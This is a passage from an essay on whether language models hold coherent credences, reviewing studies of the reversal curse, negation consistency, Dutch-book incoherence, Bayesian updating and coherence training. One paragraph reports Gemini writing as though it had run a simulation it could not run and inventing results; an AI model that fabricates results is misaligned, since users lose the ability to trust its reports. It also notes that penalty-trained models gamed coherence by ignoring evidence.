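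Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the connection in both directions and sometimes fail to recall it. The multiple-choice result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the list contains the right name, and a model could start from each name and retrieve the fact in the order in which it was learned.

The reversal curse also depends on how developers build and train a model. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the training data and raised a small model's success on reversed questions from almost zero to 50 per cent. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports no reversal curse at any scale in a diffusion model, a type of language model that doesn't have to write from left to right.

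A model can contradict itself by giving a wrong name, but not by merely failing to recall one. Suppose a model says that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, then names a different band when asked which famous band played its first gig there. Calderon and colleagues kept only questions with a single right answer, and fewer than 5 per cent of the responses were partial answers or non-answers, so most failures were probably wrong answers. Such a model resembles Jack, who knows where Beatrice Ogden lives but can't say who lives in 23-H, although Jack doesn't give a wrong name.

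### Negation, rewording and format

A more direct test is to ask about a claim and its negation. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, did this with four small models of between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. He read each model's credence from the token probabilities of its answers, much as Hofweber and colleagues do. The two credences should add up to 1, and the table shows how far the sum typically was from 1:

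| Model | Russian, yes or no | English, true or false |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.35 | 0.002 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.10 | 0.23 |

An error of 0.94 means the smallest model gave nearly the same confident answer to a claim and to its negation. The models did much better on rewordings, conjunctions and transitive comparisons within one format, but these tests are easier to pass, because a model that was certain of every claim would pass all of them.

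The models' credences in the same claim also differed between the two formats, by an average of about 4 percentage points for the 3B model and 13 for the 7B model. The 7B model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities, but its credences about mountain heights and river lengths conflicted almost as much as they could when claims were negated or reworded.

Goldstein would expect conflicts where a model doesn't know the answer, and in his derivations they arise when the model turns coherent token probabilities into text. But here the token probabilities themselves conflict. The 7B model was also highly confident on nearly every question, so it often had two confident answers that contradicted each other and did not come from a single uncertain opinion.

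Dragonevskiy gives a theoretical reason to expect such conflicts from a pure text predictor. Suppose half the writers in its training text assert a claim and half deny it. Of those who assert it, 80 per cent write formally, and of those who deny it, 80 per cent write informally. A perfect predictor will give the claim a probability of 0.8 after a formal question and 0.2 after an informal one, because the style is evidence about who is writing, though not about whether the claim is true. A trader could therefore buy a bet on the claim at the lower price and sell it at the higher one. Training on more text of the same kind wouldn't remove the conflict.

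This is a problem for Goldstein's assumption that an ideal text predictor would be semantically coherent, but it strengthens his conclusion about text predictors. The theorem doesn't cover models with further training, and Dragonevskiy accepts that his measurements are consistent with the theorem but don't test it.

### The size of the incoherence

Whether such conflicts matter depends partly on how large they are. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured their size in 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They gave each model a stock's daily returns over the previous 60 trading days and asked how likely the next day's return was to be in a given range. The four basic ranges were a large fall, a small fall, a small rise and a large rise. These and their combinations make 14 questions, excluding the impossible and the certain event. They normally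 asked each question in a separate session. The study covered 100 stock-date pairs and collected 365,100 answers.

Their measure of incoherence is the one that *Revealed Rationality* proposes as a training penalty, the largest sure profit per dollar of possible payout. In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to one or the other. The first two add up to 0.7833, which is less than the third. A bettor could buy bets that pay a third of a dollar on each of the first two for a total of 26.11 cents, and sell a bet of the same size on the third for 27.22 cents. Any payout on the first two bets would cover what the bettor owed on the third, so the bettor would keep 1.11 cents whatever happened, a profit of 0.0111 per dollar of possible payout.

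This figure is also the distance between the model's answers and the nearest coherent set of probabilities. Raising the first two answers by 0.0111 and lowering the third by the same amount brings both sides to about 0.806. No smaller adjustment would work, because the gap of 0.0334 must be divided among three numbers.

Andrews and Sarkar prove that the largest guaranteed profit from betting against a model's answers, per dollar of payout, always equals the distance from those answers to the nearest coherent set of probabilities. Nobody can guarantee a profit against coherent probabilities, and changing each price by at most 0.01 can improve a set of bets by at most 0.01 per dollar of payout. So if the answers are within 0.01 of a coherent set, the guaranteed profit can't be more than 0.01 per dollar. They also show that there is always a set of bets that guarantees a profit per dollar equal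 to the distance.

The average distance from coherence ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The football fan who gives 30, 40 and 30 per cent is about 0.13 from coherence, so Mistral's answers were less coherent than his on average. GPT-OSS-120B gave answers at least 0.01 from coherence in only 6 of the 100 cases. It also did better than much newer models, although each model used its provider's default reasoning setting, which may have affected the ranking.

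For interpretationists who require only an approximate fit, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence is no obstacle to attributing credences to it in this task, because on average some coherent set of probabilities comes within about 0.2 percentage points of every answer. No coherent set comes nearly as close to Mistral's answers, so on this view the case for attributing credences about stock returns is much stronger for GPT-OSS-120B than for Mistral.

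However, a close fit doesn't show that GPT-OSS-120B had an opinion about the stock before it was asked. Every session supplied the same 60 returns, so the model could work out similar estimates each time, as could a person with no prior views on the stock.

Random sampling was also not the main source of the remaining incoherence. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95 per cent of the time, and averaging the repetitions reduced the incoherence only a little. The model put nearly all its token probability on one number, unlike Goldstein's imaginary forecaster, which spreads it over several.

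### Coherence and accuracy

More coherent models also tended to forecast more accurately. The correlation between the coherence and accuracy rankings was 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Accuracy varied much less than coherence, with Brier scores (here the average squared error) between 0.197 and 0.216. Some models' training data extended past the test period, which may have improved their accuracy scores.

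*Revealed Rationality* describes a similar finding by Paleka and colleagues, whose tests cover negation, conjunction and conditional probability. The forecasters that did better on these tests were also more accurate.

These correlations make it less likely that coherence is just a matter of style. If a model's probabilities come from a good estimate of what will happen, they should be both fairly accurate and fairly coherent. Still, probabilities can be coherent without being accurate. In Andrews and Sarkar's example, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent is perfectly coherent but nearly always wrong.

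### Harder questions and irrelevant details

Incoherence increased when the questions had more logical connections between them. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about two stocks separately and then about combinations, such as both falling sharply on the same day. Including the combinations raised the average incoherence by 0.0024, more than the model's average incoherence in the basic test.

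Adding questions can never lower this measure of incoherence, so another comparison used question sets of equal size. In some sets, the probabilities of several combined events had to add up to the probability of a single event. The other sets lacked this connection. The model's answers were more incoherent on the connected sets, by about 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days. The model may therefore be very close to coherent on simple questions because they give it few ways to be incoherent.

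Some changes to the prompt had a larger effect. The researchers added notes that should make no difference, for example that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70 per cent. Most of these notes increased incoherence. One of the largest increases came from a note that the person knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 per cent.

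That remark came with every question, so it could have made a model's probabilities incoherent. Suppose a model would otherwise give 10 per cent to a large fall and 90 per cent to anything else. If the remark moves each answer a tenth of the way towards 70, they become 16 and 88, which add up to 104.

A table of how often past returns had fallen in each range reduced incoherence, but a recent headline about the company increased it, despite being relevant. Instructions to count the past returns in each range and then adjust the result by judgment also increased it, perhaps because the model adjusted each answer separately.

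An interpretationist could still explain many of these answers by attributing to the model both credences and a bias towards numbers in the prompt, as psychologists do with people. But the approximate fit would then hold only under particular conditions, and the model's credence in a large fall would depend partly on the phone battery level mentioned in the prompt.

### Separate conversations and a single one

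When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence fell almost to zero, and rounding could account for what remained. Asking about an event and its complement together also reduced incoherence, while pairing less closely related events increased it. So the model could apply the rules of probability to these questions, but didn't always do so when asked only one at a time.

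They tried this with only one model. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared separate and shared conversations for three: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B. They used 30 groups of questions about future events. Ten groups paired a question with its negation, ten paired it with a rewording, and ten asked whether a quantity would pass each of six thresholds. These are some of Gemini's answers in separate conversations, with their distance from coherence on Andrews and Sarkar's measure:

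| Events | Stated probabilities | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| A Democrat wins the 2028 US presidential election; a candidate who isn't a Democrat wins | 50%, 55% | 0.025 |
| China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026; it doesn't | 35%, 88% | 0.115 |
| Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026; at least 75% | 60%, 80% | 0.10 |
| Conflict between India and Pakistan causes at least 1,000 deaths before 2027; the death toll reaches four figures | 3%, 10% | 0.035 |

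In separate conversations, more than half the groups contained a violation for almost every combination of model and rule. In a single conversation, the share of groups with a violation fell to 10 per cent for Gemini and one in 30 for Gemma.

The rates are high partly because Filbry and colleagues counted every violation, however small. By that standard, even GPT-OSS-120B would have failed in at least 48 of Andrews and Sarkar's 100 cases. Sampling can also produce different answers to the same question, so the wording may not account for every difference. But the discrepancies in the table are too large to dismiss as rounding. These prompts also gave the models no data from which to recalculate the same estimate each time.

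Some of the rewordings weren't exact, but that doesn't always justify the difference in the model's answers. In one pair, the first question was whether courts would "block" restrictions on postal voting, and the second was whether they would "strike down" the restrictions. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so blocking should be at least as probable as striking down. Gemini gave blocking a probability of 30 per cent and striking down 35 per cent.

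Filbry and colleagues attribute the conflicts between conversations to the lack of a lasting common representation, not to an inability to apply the rules. This is consistent with the proposal that the believer is the agent of the context, but doesn't establish it. Once "50%" is in the conversation, a model needs only subtraction to answer the negated question. In Andrews and Sarkar's single prompt, the model could also consider all 14 events before answering about any of them. Their result is therefore evidence that considering the questions together produces coherence, but it doesn't test whether an earlier answer commits the model to anything.

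### Revising probabilities

A believer should also revise its beliefs when the evidence changes. Under Bayes' rule, it multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Filbry and colleagues tested this with invented proteins. In one problem, four proteins were equally likely at the start. A measurement was about 29 times as probable for the first as for the second, and practically impossible for the other two. The correct probabilities for the first two are therefore 96.7 and 3.3 per cent. Gemma answered 64.3 and 35.7 per cent without reasoning, but got both exactly right when it reasoned first.

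Without reasoning, all five models in this part of the study updated their probabilities badly, and relying on those probabilities to choose experiments reduced the final success rate by at least 30 per cent. With reasoning, Gemma performed as well as an ideal Bayesian on the simpler protein problems.

Harder problems required a computer simulation. When Gemini could not run one, it wrote as though it had and invented results, including a probability of 85 per cent for a protein whose correct figure was 26 per cent. When the researchers let it run code, it wrote a suitable program and came within about 1.5 percentage points of the correct probability for every protein.

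The protein problems gave a model all the probabilities it needed, so a correct answer mainly shows that the model could do the calculation. A student can solve such a problem without believing anything about the proteins.

The researchers' version of twenty questions is closer to a test of belief. A model guessed an animal, and the researchers judged its updates against its own estimates of how well each animal would fit the answers. With reasoning, Gemma remained mostly consistent for up to ten questions. This is some evidence of the capacity for rational revision that Grace Helton requires of believers, although only within a single conversation.

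### How training changes coherence

Better forecasters tend to be more coherent, so training for accuracy might also improve coherence. Chandak and colleagues' results support this. They trained a model to forecast real events, and it did better on Paleka's consistency tests even though its reward didn't depend on consistency.

Unlike Chandak and colleagues, Dragonevskiy found that training a 1.5B model to answer factual questions made it more accurate but less coherent. Its accuracy rose from 55 to 86 per cent, while its incoherence rose from 0.24 to 0.33 on negations and from 0.004 to 0.02 on transitive comparisons. When he repeated the experiment with more training runs, the change on transitive comparisons appeared again, but the change on negations was small compared with the differences between runs. The two studies don't directly conflict, because he trained a small model on settled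 facts, whereas Chandak and colleagues rewarded forecasts of uncertain events.

Dragonevskiy then added a penalty equal to the profit that a trader could make from the model's credences. Incoherence on negations fell to 0.003, but in half the runs the model either gave every claim a probability of about 0.5 or gave extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but had little to do with the truth. In the repeat with more runs, he also penalized inaccurate credences. Incoherence on negations fell to 0.0015, and accuracy was 85 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for factual training alone in the same experiment. The improvement carried over to transitive comparisons, which the penalty hadn't covered.

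This suggests that incoherence is not a permanent feature of models that produce text one token at a time. But the failed runs are a reason to be cautious about coherent answers too, because a model can learn to give them by ignoring the evidence.

### Understanding as resistance to exploitation

Andrews and Sarkar describe coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to its "true" beliefs. Dragonevskiy instead proposes to define understanding by how well a model's credences resist exploitation.

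On his definition, a model understands a set of words to a certain degree if no trader can guarantee more than a certain profit by betting on claims that use them, given a limit on how many related claims the trader may combine. A trader who can combine two claims can exploit inconsistencies in how the model handles negation and rewording, and one who can combine three can also exploit inconsistencies in how it handles conjunction and transitivity. By this standard, the 7B model understood "is the capital of" but not "is higher than".

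The limit exists because checking a large set of claims for full coherence can take an impractical amount of computation, as Cherniak's truth table illustrates. Nobody could meet a standard of perfect coherence, so Dragonevskiy treats understanding as a matter of degree.

The definition implies that the models that gave everything a probability of 0.5 understand the words well, because they resist exploitation over negation and rewording. That would be a strange thing to say of them. Dragonevskiy accepts that coherence isn't sufficient for knowledge and adds an accuracy requirement in training, but his definition of understanding doesn't include it.

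People create the opposite problem for Dragonevskiy's measure. Most of the students who read about Linda judged that she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, so a trader could have exploited them. The students surely knew what "bank teller" and "and" mean, so the more natural explanation is that they made a mistake about probability. Dragonevskiy could say that their understanding was imperfect, since his definition allows for degrees, but his measure can't distinguish a mistake about probability from a failure to understand.
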